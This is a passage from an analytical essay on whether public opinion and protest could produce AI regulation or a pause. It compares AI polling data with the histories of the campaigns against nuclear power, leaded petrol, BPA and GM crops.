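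On this evidence, a large majority for regulating AI improves the chances of a law but doesn't make one likely. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports the same view among 43 percent of those who expect AI to have a very positive impact.

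### Judging the danger and judging the rule

Complexity can make it hard for people to judge whether a danger is real and whether a proposed rule would reduce it. People worry about AI even though the danger is hard to judge, but they may support a law that wouldn't reduce it. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac didn't specify who would write the standards or what a company would have to prove, so either a strict licensing system or a short checklist would have qualified.

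Voters can sometimes judge a rule without understanding its details. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated ballot proposals on insurance. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed voters and found that those who knew few details, but knew which proposals the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed. That shortcut is less reliable for AI, because some AI companies ask for regulation. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills 2026), Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One says he suspects these companies want rules that won't do much. Since 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, a company's endorsement might also turn people against a rule that would help.

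A simple demand gets around technical complexity if it fits the danger. The dispute over lead in petrol involved blood measurements, tests of children's intelligence and engine design. In Britain the Campaign for Lead-Free Air, which started in 1982, reduced all this to the demand in its name. The government had planned only to lower the amount of lead. In April 1983 a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol, and ministers accepted the same day. The commission's scientists deserve some of the credit, but the slogan was also a good one, because lead was itself the poison and any laboratory could check whether petrol contained it.

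The campaign against bisphenol A, or BPA, made an equally simple demand. BPA is an ingredient of some hard plastics and can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Parents and health groups wanted baby bottles without it, and manufacturers had already stopped using it in bottles by 2012, when American regulators withdrew permission for that use. But makers of many other products switched to close chemical relatives such as bisphenol S, and could truthfully print "BPA-free" on the label. *Bisphenol S and F* (2015), a research review by Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden, found the substitutes about as hormonally active as BPA. The campaign had targeted only one of several chemicals that share the same dangerous effect.

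A ban on training AI systems above a fixed amount of computation could fail in the same way if companies learned to build equally dangerous systems with less computation. Requiring companies to prove that a system is safe addresses the danger more directly, but compliance is harder to check than the amount of lead in petrol.

### American opinion in late 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples, leaving out polls of people who sign up online to answer questions. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, but the figures depended on the answers available. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle option. Quinnipiac offered no middle option in September, and 34 percent expected AI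 to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now, though Pew has changed the wording slightly.

Americans who use AI daily are about as worried about it as Americans overall. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers, 2026) reports that half of Americans are worried about AI, as are 48 percent of daily users. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI will reassure people, as familiarity with an industry seems to have reassured communities facing an energy project. People in other countries may be harder to alarm. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries.

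Campaigners for a pause can easily read too much into these polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. When Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Only the second answer resembles what PauseAI US demands.

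Quinnipiac's questions about danger differ even more. In one, 73 percent of respondents were at least "somewhat" concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when the pollsters made people choose, only 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and 52 percent about humans using AI to do so.

Seismic has reported a fall in concern about people losing control of AI, but a change in the survey question could produce such a fall without anyone changing their mind. If pollsters first ask whether people worry about loss of control and later ask what worries them most, the figure will almost certainly drop. A longer list of worries has a similar effect, because someone who once picked loss of control may now pick electricity bills. The surveys can show a real fall only if they used the same wording, the same list and the same kind of sample.

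Other evidence makes a general decline in concern seem doubtful. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov uses the kind of online panel that Roser left out, so its trend is probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

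### From concern to votes

The figures for salience are much lower, and at first they seem to contradict each other. Mills quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, on what drove people's votes in November. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites two sets of NBC results. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters.

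| Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country, July | Under 0.5% named "advancement of computers/technology" | Gallup |
| Most important issue, October | 3% chose AI data centres | NBC, cited by Reason |
| What drove your vote, November | 1% chose AI, the lowest of all the options | Cygnal, quoted by Mills |
| How much data centres mattered to your vote, November | More than half said they were crucial or a major factor | NBC exit polls, cited by Reason |
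| Voters' top three issues, in the view of congressional staff, April | 6% included AI or data centres, 93% the cost of living | Punchbowl News |

Both NBC results can be right, because people who rate issues one at a time can call half a dozen of them major, but will often name the economy if they have to pick one, as about 4 in 10 voters did in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The categories also overlap, since a person who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill may answer "cost of living". None of the questions was about extinction, and even the exit poll is no evidence that many people voted on it.

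People can therefore worry about AI and support a rule without basing their vote on the issue, and politicians mostly count votes. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 73,000 worry that AI threatens human survival and 86,000 want safety standards, but only 1,000 choose a candidate based on AI policy, and 800 of those want the standards. A candidate who supports the standards against an opponent who doesn't will win 800 of these votes and lose 200. That lead of 600 matters in a very close race, but in most races a candidate could reasonably prefer a large donation from the industry.

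If both candidates support the standards, the issue decides no votes, even though it has changed what both promise. Something like this may have happened with data centres. Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and Reason magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the two parties differed little on the issue. A tiny effect on vote choice therefore doesn't prove that politicians are ignoring an issue.

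### What campaigners lose when people pay attention

Data centres get the most public attention of any AI policy issue, and they are also where the parties in Congress differ most. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a booster. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. One subject out of five can't show that attention caused the division, and Republicans may have been following President Trump, who has defended data centres. Voters were less divided. According to the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in areas that restricted data centres.

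The trend in YouGov's polling is more worrying for a campaign that wants both parties' support. In 2023 conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 they were 17 points less likely. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. AP-NORC found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. If one party does adopt the cause, it may pass a law quickly when it governs, but the other party may repeal it later.

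Public attention also takes some control away from experts. In quiet politics, people who know the subject have more influence, and they include safety researchers advising officials as well as company lobbyists. Legislators who answer to angry voters will listen less to a researcher who points out that a popular bill would do nothing about the main danger. Leicht's warning that a movement's demands can drift away from its founders' applies here too. Even so, researchers would be mistaken to keep the public out, because companies can afford far more experts than their critics can.

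Public attention rarely lasts, either. After a law passes, officials still have to decide which systems need testing and what counts as an adequate test. By then most voters have turned to other issues, and companies regain much of their advantage unless campaigners still have people who can follow the details.

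## What did the movement against nuclear power achieve?

Some opponents of nuclear power could follow the technical details, and some of them spent decades in licensing hearings and courtrooms. Opponents kept nuclear power out of Denmark, Ireland and Norway altogether, but in France a movement as strong as any in Europe stopped almost none of the country's nuclear programme. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about why the results differed and whether the industry would have shrunk without any protest.

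### From local disputes to national politics

In 1958 the electricity company Pacific Gas & Electric announced plans for a reactor at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. Piazza and Perretti recount in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (2019) that local people first complained the reactor would spoil the coast, then questioned its safety. Their group grew from about a dozen people to nearly 2,000, and the company abandoned the plan in 1964. A geological fault under the site helped the campaign.

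Most reactors that American companies ordered in the 1960s met little or no opposition. National movements formed in the 1970s, when governments worried about oil were planning many more. Early in 1975 a few hundred people occupied a reactor site at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. Police removed them, but several thousand people retook the site, and the occupation lasted most of the year. Wyhl inspired the Americans who founded the Clamshell Alliance to fight a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977. The plant still began operating in 1990.

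### Kitschelt's four democracies

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. In all four countries, similar groups had protested against similar alliances of companies and officials, so Kitschelt looked to the political systems to explain the differences between countries. He asked how easily outsiders could get a demand considered and how well the government could carry out its decisions.

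| | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Good at carrying out policy | Sweden | France |
| Poor at carrying out policy | United States | West Germany |

He argued that opponents work through parties, hearings and lawsuits in an open political system, but occupy sites and fight the police in a closed one. The student movements of the late 1960s had followed the same pattern and were angrier in France and West Germany than in the other two countries. A government that carries out policy well can change course or press on despite opposition, while a weaker one tends to be unable to do either.

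Kitschelt also considered whether countries without strong oil companies protected nuclear power more. That would explain France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power. His own explanation has only one country in each category, so something else peculiar to Sweden or France could account for the outcome there.

### Kolb's 18 countries

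In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb wanted to study more cases, including countries where the movement had been weak. He started with the 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He left out the former communist states, which had no anti-nuclear movement in the period he studied, and eight countries on which he found too little good research in English. He measured outcomes only until just before the Chernobyl accident.

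He measured success as the number of reactors a country dropped divided by the number it had intended to have. The Netherlands had two reactors and gave up plans for three more, so its success rate was 3/5, or 60 percent. Earlier researchers had compared actual capacity with official forecasts, but the result depended on which forecast they used. Belgium exceeded its 1974 forecast by 324 percent but its 1982 forecast by only 4 percent. Koopmans and Duyvendak relied on 1974 plans, so their figures are open to the same criticism.

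| Country | Reactors dropped (%) | Movement strength (0–8) | Conflict among parties (0–3) | Openness of institutions (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 100 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Denmark | 100 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ireland | 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Norway | 100 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 60 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 44 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| United States | 40 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
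| Spain | 39 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| West Germany | 34 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Italy | 25 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Finland | 20 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sweden | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Belgium | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The strength score adds up mass protest and local resistance. The openness score adds up six features, including federalism, referendums and strong courts. Kolb then tested eight hypotheses about which factors are associated with success. He compared every pair of countries to see whether the one that ranked higher on a possible cause also dropped a larger share of its reactors. The resulting correlation runs from −1 to +1, and an asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

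| Possible cause | All 18 countries | The 14 that had already started a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict among parties | 0.63* | 0.59* |
| No programme yet when the movement began | 0.60* | – |
| Small population | 0.58* | 0.20 |
| Public hostility to nuclear power | 0.57* | 0.43* |
| Strength of the movement | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Open institutions | 0.11 | 0.51* |
| Dependence on imported energy | 0.02 | −0.27 |
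| Voters switching between parties | 0.01 | −0.20 |

(Kolb expected import dependence to hurt the movement and all the other factors to help it.)

Whichever group of countries Kolb used, movements did better where parties disagreed and where the public was hostile to nuclear power. He concludes that a strong movement helps only when the political setting is favourable, and France is his best example. Among the 14 countries, movement strength combined with open institutions predicted success slightly better (0.56) than open institutions alone. But he probably dismisses strength on its own too quickly, because with so few countries a moderate correlation will often fail a significance test even if the effect is real.

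The result for party conflict also needs some caution. Kolb scored party conflict from histories written after the outcome. A country gets a 3 if a major party opposed new reactors, which is close to the outcome itself. Parties may also have turned against reactors that were already in trouble.

Kolb's conclusion that open institutions matter does not quite support Kitschelt, because the two measured openness differently. Kitschelt considered whether politicians listened, while Kolb counted the places where an opponent could obstruct them. Kitschelt therefore called Sweden open and West Germany closed, whereas Kolb gives Sweden 2 points for openness and West Germany 8.

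### Was it easier to prevent a first reactor?

Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had no nuclear programme when their movements began, and none of them built one. The other 14 countries dropped 26 percent of their reactors on average. Kolb attributes the difference to sunk costs. A government that has spent heavily on reactors is reluctant to write the money off, so its opponents can only obstruct construction, and they need courts, federalism or referendums to do that. This would explain why open institutions matter only in countries that already had a nuclear programme.

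The four countries were also small, with divided parties and publics hostile to nuclear power, so Kolb can't fully separate the effect of starting early from the effects of these conditions. Their victories also involved fewer reactors. Denmark's first plan was for a single reactor, while the 40 percent in the United States represents dozens.

Austria's government had already paid for and built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf when 50.47 percent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. The governing Social Democrats had called the vote expecting to win, and Kolb thinks they would have won if most conservative leaders hadn't urged people to vote no.

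### Three ways protest changed policy

Correlations don't show how a demonstration leads to a cancelled reactor. Kolb proposes three mechanisms (disruption, judicial and public preference) and traces them in six countries.

Disruption works by causing a crisis that politicians can end only with concessions. It takes very large protests, divided parties and a risk that some politicians will lose votes. West Germany met these conditions after the 1976 federal election, in which every party had kept quiet about nuclear power. Soon after the election, builders moved their equipment onto the Brokdorf reactor site overnight, and the authorities then announced a permit for the reactor. Two weeks later ten thousand people came to the site, and many fought the police. Brokdorf dominated the national news, and regional branches of both governing parties turned against nuclear power. The authorities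 issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

In France, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched on the Creys-Malville reactor in July 1977, and that day also ended in violence. The French movement never recovered. The parties argued along the usual left-right lines about who should own the industry and who should profit from it, and the Greens won too few votes to threaten the other parties. Yet by Kolb's figures, French voters switched parties more than voters in any of the other countries, and Germans switched less than most. Kolb replies that vote switching matters only when the issue itself causes it. That is plausible, but he needed this argument because overall vote switching did not fit the outcomes.

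Courts helped opponents of nuclear power where the law gave judges questions of substance to decide, institutions were open and politicians disagreed. A 1976 amendment required German plants to take every precaution that science and technology allowed, and judges had to work out what that meant. In 1977 they halted work at four plants. France had no atomic energy law, so opponents could sue over little except procedure. They challenged more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost nearly every case.

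Few of these victories lasted, even in Germany. Kitschelt notes that no appeal court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence, and Kolb found only one German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, that eventually closed because of lawsuits. But the delays were expensive. In a hypothetical example, a company that borrowed $1 billion at 12 percent interest would owe about $1.76 billion after a five-year delay, without having sold any electricity. Officials also tried to make each new permit withstand any objection a judge might accept, which slowed every later project.

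The public preference mechanism is the simplest. Politicians fear losing votes, or they are voted out and others take over. In August 1976 the Danish prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, saw polls showing strong opposition and shelved the nuclear plans. In Ireland about 15,000 people attended a festival against a plant at Carnsore Point in 1978. The main opposition party backed away from nuclear power in May 1980, and the government postponed the plant the same month. In Spain a new Socialist government took office in 1982 and suspended five plants under construction.

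Kolb expects this to happen only when voters care a good deal about the issue and the parties are split. The Irish evidence is thin because he had no poll from 1980 and estimated opinion that year by drawing a straight line between polls from 1978 and 1982. He also admits that hardly anyone has studied whether protest changed public opinion. Koopmans and Duyvendak thought that opinion mostly followed policy.

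### Would construction have stopped anyway?

Electricity companies had reasons besides protest to stop building reactors. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand grew far more slowly than they had forecast, while inflation made construction more expensive. Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, argues that the industry's decline caused the American movement. Adair says politicians and companies rushed to defend the weakened industry, which gave people a visible target and a sense of injustice. The dates partly support this argument, since American orders peaked in the early 1970s and protest took off after 1975. But protesters had already stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay while the industry was still growing.

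American companies planned 237 reactors and cancelled 108 of them. Piazza and Perretti's map shows many planned reactors in the South and Midwest but relatively few protests there. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility in the South, cancelled eight unfinished reactors between 1982 and 1984, mainly because it no longer needed the electricity, so protesters deserve little credit for those cancellations.

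Economics explains the differences between countries less well. Demand slowed across the rich world, yet France built nearly everything it had planned, so slower demand was not enough by itself to stop a determined government. That doesn't prove protest was the deciding factor elsewhere, because a state-owned French utility could ignore costs that would have ruined a private American one.

Kolb adds that protest was one reason reactors became so expensive. He cites Charles Komanoff's 1981 cost study for the claim that stricter standards, which protesters had helped bring about, doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity. He also cites a German estimate from the same year that nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 without court delays and new safety rules. That would make protest and regulation responsible for more than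 half the price. But the estimate appeared in an industry magazine, and the industry had an interest in blaming its opponents. Some of the new rules would surely have come without protest, especially after Three Mile Island.

Cancellations also led to more protest. Piazza and Perretti matched 341 protests reported in the *New York Times* with every county within 100 miles of a planned reactor. Each nearby cancellation was followed by 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest, and each completed reactor by 14 percent less. Finding many protests and many cancelled reactors in the same place is therefore weak evidence that the protests came first. Companies also learned from earlier disputes. After Bodega Bay, Pacific Gas & Electric dropped a plan for another scenic stretch of coast, and in return the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, supported its reactors at Diablo Canyon.

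Kolb's measure can't show how much the movement achieved. He counts reactors that a country planned but never built, without explaining how he excluded those it dropped for lack of demand. He must have judged which cancellations to count, because France scores 0 even though its government cancelled the Plogoff reactors in 1981. Protest probably explains most of Denmark's rejection of nuclear power and much of the German halt, but a smaller part of the American cancellations.

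### What the success cost

Countries that still needed the electricity usually burned another fuel instead. Denmark is a fairly clear example because it relied mainly on coal in the 1980s. If its 1,000-megawatt reactor had run three-quarters of the time, it would have produced about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. Coal plants emit roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so generating the same electricity from coal would have emitted about 6 million tonnes a year, around a tenth of Danish emissions at the time. If the reactor would have failed for other reasons anyway, the protests did not add to emissions.

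The best estimate of the cost of nuclear closures in a large country is for Germany after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution because coal plants ran more. They thought the reduction in accident risk was worth much less.

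Protesters are responsible for only part of that cost. Harrison guessed that protest made the phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely, which would put the expected cost of the protests at €0.3 billion to €2.4 billion a year. Campaigners who consider only one danger can easily increase another. Few in the 1970s were thinking about carbon dioxide, but coal smoke was already killing people.

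### Reversals

Several of the movement's victories have recently been reversed. Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, but in September 2026 its Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law allowing it again, according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). Any new Italian reactor is still years away. The Netherlands halted its nuclear plans in the 1990s but has decided since 2022 to build new plants, as Sietsma (2025) describes in *Comparative case study between the Nuclear Energy Policies*. In Spain, parties that favour nuclear power won the general election in November 2026. Energy was far from the main issue in that election, according to Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026).

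The day before the Spanish vote, about 62 percent of voters in a Taiwanese referendum chose to scrap the "nuclear-free homeland" policy (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The opposition party behind the referendum had argued that Taiwan's AI and chip industries need the power. But Wu (2026), in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, quotes a political scientist who said the subject barely came up in the campaign. The result doesn't restart any reactor, and the cabinet still insists on assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus.

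The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen three closed nuclear plants, including one on Three Mile Island, largely to supply data centres. All three had closed mainly because their electricity cost too much, according to *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (nuclear-news, 2026). This supports the economic explanation, at least for closures. Congress is also reconsidering the procedures that opponents once used. In September, a House committee unanimously approved six bills, including one on mandatory licensing hearings (Finan, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, 2026).

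Still, Italy went without nuclear power for more than 35 years. A country that stops building reactors loses its engineers and suppliers, and a new plant can take well over a decade, so the effects of the decision last long after a government reverses it.

### What an AI campaign would have to match

People who live near a proposed reactor can object before it is built. AI campaigners can oppose data centres in a similar way, and voters have blocked many of them. Stopping the reactor at Wyhl kept its risk away from the area, but a company that one county turns away can build a data centre in another, and a model trained there can be used anywhere.

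American reactors needed one licence for construction and another for operation, and the hearings gave opponents a chance to delay them. Few governments, if any, require a company to get a licence before it trains a powerful AI model. Lawsuits against AI developers would also need a law as demanding as Germany's. If a developer had to take every precaution that science allowed, a judge could ask whether anyone knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. Without such a law, AI campaigners are closer to the position of French opponents of nuclear power, who could argue only about procedure.

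Kolb's finding about first programmes is more encouraging for campaigners, since nobody has yet built the superintelligence they want to ban. But companies have already spent enormous sums on developing it, and they sell what they build along the way, so governments may treat AI as an established industry. A pause would also be far easier to reverse than the cancellation of a reactor, because a company that stops training keeps its chips, its staff and its latest model, and could start again within weeks of getting permission.

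## Why did the campaign against GM crops succeed in Europe and not in the United States?

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, could not point to an accident comparable to Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, as opponents of nuclear power could. Even so, between 1996 and 1999 the number of European Union countries where most people opposed GM food rose from four to ten, out of fifteen. European governments then approved no new GM crops for about five years. American campaigners warned of many of the same dangers, yet by 2016 the United States had more land under GM crops than any other country.

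### From the 1980s to the halt in approvals

Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, trace the movement against GM crops to the United States in the 1970s, though many people believe that European food culture and mad cow disease produced it. In Europe, each dispute of the 1980s stayed within one country. Denmark's parliament passed a law on gene technology in June 1986, and the argument there had faded by the end of the decade. In France, hardly anyone took an interest for almost twenty years. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, writes that an observer in the early 1990s might have thought the conflict was over.

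In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate beef. The disease had nothing to do with gene technology, but officials had spent years telling people that beef was safe, and food authorities across Europe lost much of the public's trust. Late that year, unlabelled shipments of American soya and maize arrived in European ports with GM and ordinary crops mixed together. Soya and maize go into so many processed foods that shoppers couldn't avoid them. Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food, accusing American companies of forcing a possibly dangerous product on people. AI campaigners can make a similar complaint about consent, but shoppers in 1996 could easily picture what they hadn't agreed to because it was in their food.

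In February 1997 newspapers reported that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Cloning has little to do with genetically modified maize, but the news was the first that many Greeks and Italians had heard of biotechnology, and it made them uneasy.

Austria's first field trial of a GM crop became a scandal in the spring of 1996. Early in 1997, Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved. That April, more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM technology. France and Greece banned types of GM rapeseed in 1998.

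The British reacted later. In the summer of 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that he had evidence of harm from GM food, and lost his job. When a group of scientists defended him in February 1999, GM food led the British news for more than a week, and all the major supermarkets promised to remove it from their own-brand products. The frozen food chain Iceland had done so a year earlier. In March seven European chains formed a consortium for the same purpose, as Willman (1999) reported in the Financial Times.

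That summer France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block every new approval until the EU tightened its rules. The halt lasted until May 2004, by which time companies had to label GM food and trace it through the supply chain. The first national bans came two years before most British supermarkets acted, so the supermarkets can't have started the change in policy, though they probably sped it up.

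### Opinion and planting

Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, gives the results of two European surveys.

| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 (%) | Opposed, 1999 (%) | Change (points) | Blocked approvals in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 30 | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | 26 | Yes |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 | 25 | |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 20 | |
| France | 46 | 65 | 19 | Yes |
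| Ireland | 27 | 44 | 17 | |
| Portugal | 28 | 45 | 17 | |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | 12 | Yes |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 10 | |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | 8 | Yes |
| Finland | 23 | 31 | 8 | |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | 7 | |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 3 | |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 1 | |
| Sweden | 58 | 59 | 1 | |

(Mohorčich's text gives 51 percent for Britain in 1999.)

Opposition in 1999 averaged 66 percent in the five countries that blocked approvals and 46 percent in the other ten. The difference fits the idea that governments were responding to voters, but the survey came after several bans, and a ban may lead people to think something is wrong. Koopmans and Duyvendak thought this had happened with nuclear power.

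Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep made news in all fifteen EU countries, yet most people in Spain, Finland and the Netherlands didn't oppose GM food in 1999. Spanish farmers had been growing it commercially since 1998. The news had very different effects depending on what was already happening in each country, as did the fallout from Chernobyl.

Researchers disagree about how the press affected opinion. Mohorčich cites George Gaskell's finding that opposition grew with the amount of coverage, whether or not the coverage was hostile. Harrison thinks tone mattered more and that quantity alone probably had no effect. He points out that coverage of AI had grown for a decade without making people much more negative about it. This is a fair reason to doubt that Gaskell's finding applies to every technology.

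In 2016 American farmers grew GM crops on roughly 700 times as much land as European farmers did. The United States had 72 million hectares, about 39 percent of the world total of 185 million. Europeans grew a single type of GM maize on about 100,000 hectares, mostly in Spain.

### The supermarkets

In *Targeting capital* (2009), Schurman and Munro compare Britain, where the campaign effectively closed the market to GM food, with the United States, where it had a negligible effect. They explain the difference partly by how each country's food industry was organised, and by the culture of its businesses.

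According to Mohorčich's summary of their later book, twenty years of mergers had left Europe with a few very large supermarket chains that competed fiercely, often on quality. Many sold food under their own names. Codron, Grunert and colleagues note in *Retail Sector Responses to Changing Consumer Preferences* that European shoppers associated these own brands with quality and safety. A customer who disliked what was in an own-brand pie would blame the supermarket. A chain that wanted to remove GM soya could tell its suppliers to find another source, and they would pass the demand on to grain traders and farmers. Farmers outside Europe avoided GM seed because they feared losing European customers.

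Giving in also cost the supermarket chains little. GM crops were no tastier or healthier than ordinary ones. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, cites an estimate that if every farmer in the world switched to GM varieties, maize would be at most 4.9 percent cheaper and soya 1.7 percent. By refusing GM ingredients, a chain avoided a large risk to its reputation and gave up only a small saving.

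By 2005, 49 of 60 leading food companies had a policy against GM ingredients in their own brands, at least in their main market, according to a survey on the campaign site GMWatch (2005). The victory was incomplete, because many farm animals ate imported GM soya and shops did not have to label the meat. In 2013 four British chains stopped requiring GM-free feed for poultry and eggs. They said they couldn't get enough of it, though a critic quoted by GMWatch thought they were more likely trying to cut costs.

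American supermarkets had less power than European ones over the companies that handled and processed grain. American campaigners won where a few well-known buyers sold something people ate directly. Restaurant chains worried about campaigns against their chips and told farmers so, and the GM potato disappeared. Frito-Lay, Heinz and the baby food company Gerber gave up GM ingredients in 1999. But most American GM maize and soya became animal feed, oil or syrup, which shoppers hardly notice. These cases are some of the best evidence for the supply-chain explanation, because the outcomes differed within one country under the same regulators.

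### Farmers, regulators and the power to block

In Europe, the campaign turned food companies against the firms that made the seeds. Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, argue that American seed companies, farmers and food processors stayed united. American farmers had planted the crops and wanted to keep selling them. Some consumer groups that might have opposed the crops were undecided. The Nation's *Food Fight Comes to America* reports that Michael Jacobson, head of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, worried that compulsory labels could end a technology that might produce better food.

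Three federal agencies regulated GM crops in the United States, and Americans trusted them more than Europeans trusted their own regulators. The agencies judged the finished product and treated a GM crop much like any other new crop. Since 1990, EU law had required a special procedure for every crop made by genetic engineering, which let opponents object to each one. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied sympathetic governments with scientific papers and experts, and the governments' requests for more data slowed approvals until they stopped.

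Individual governments could also change the rules for the whole EU, through a process Bernauer calls "ratcheting up". When one country banned a crop that its neighbours allowed, the ban threatened free trade in food within the EU. The European Commission and the governments friendlier to GM crops could not persuade the strict countries to relax their rules, because voters there wouldn't accept it. The Commission and these governments accepted strict common rules because they preferred them to a divided market. An American state had much less freedom to set its own rules, so a campaign that won over one state government would have gained far less than the Austrian campaign did.

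### Which explanations have been tested?

Comparing Europe with the United States gives researchers only two cases, which differed in trust, shops, farm interests and political institutions. Any of these differences could explain why the campaign succeeded only in Europe. The explanations are better supported where researchers can trace each step that led to the outcome, or compare places within Europe or within the United States.

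European governments' power to block GM crops is the best-supported explanation, since their bans and the 1999 declaration are on record and stopped approvals directly. It is less certain how much the lack of this power contributed to the campaign's failure in the United States. Bernauer thinks American rules stayed loose mainly because most people weren't upset about GM crops, so nobody has seen what the states could do under strong public pressure.

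Supermarket concentration does not fully explain the difference either. Finland had one of the most concentrated grocery trades in Europe and saw little protest. Italy and Greece, where small shops still sold much of the food, joined the block on approvals. Powerful supermarket chains probably helped the campaign where people were already angry, as in Britain.

Europeans were much more favourable to gene technology in medicine than to GM crops, so a general fear of new technology explains their opposition poorly. In the summer of 1996, British shoppers bought more of one company's tomato paste than of any rival's, although it was labelled as made from genetically altered tomatoes. European and American policies on biotechnology were similar in the mid-1980s, and American regulators had often been stricter on other hazards, so a cautious European "regulatory culture" does not explain much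 either.

Bernauer also rejects the American accusation that the rules were protectionism in disguise. The supermarkets and food processors that came to support stricter rules did so under pressure from campaigners, and they weren't competing with American farmers.

The effect of mad cow disease is harder to judge. The disease very plausibly made people readier to believe the campaign, and the timing fits, but it can't explain the differences between European countries. Nobody knows what would have happened if the American ships had arrived a year before the disease made headlines.

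### Harrison's lessons for AI

Harrison used this case to ask whether protest could bring about an American pause on AI within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history, surveyed six historians, and spent about ten more hours drawing lessons, which he says he is less sure of.

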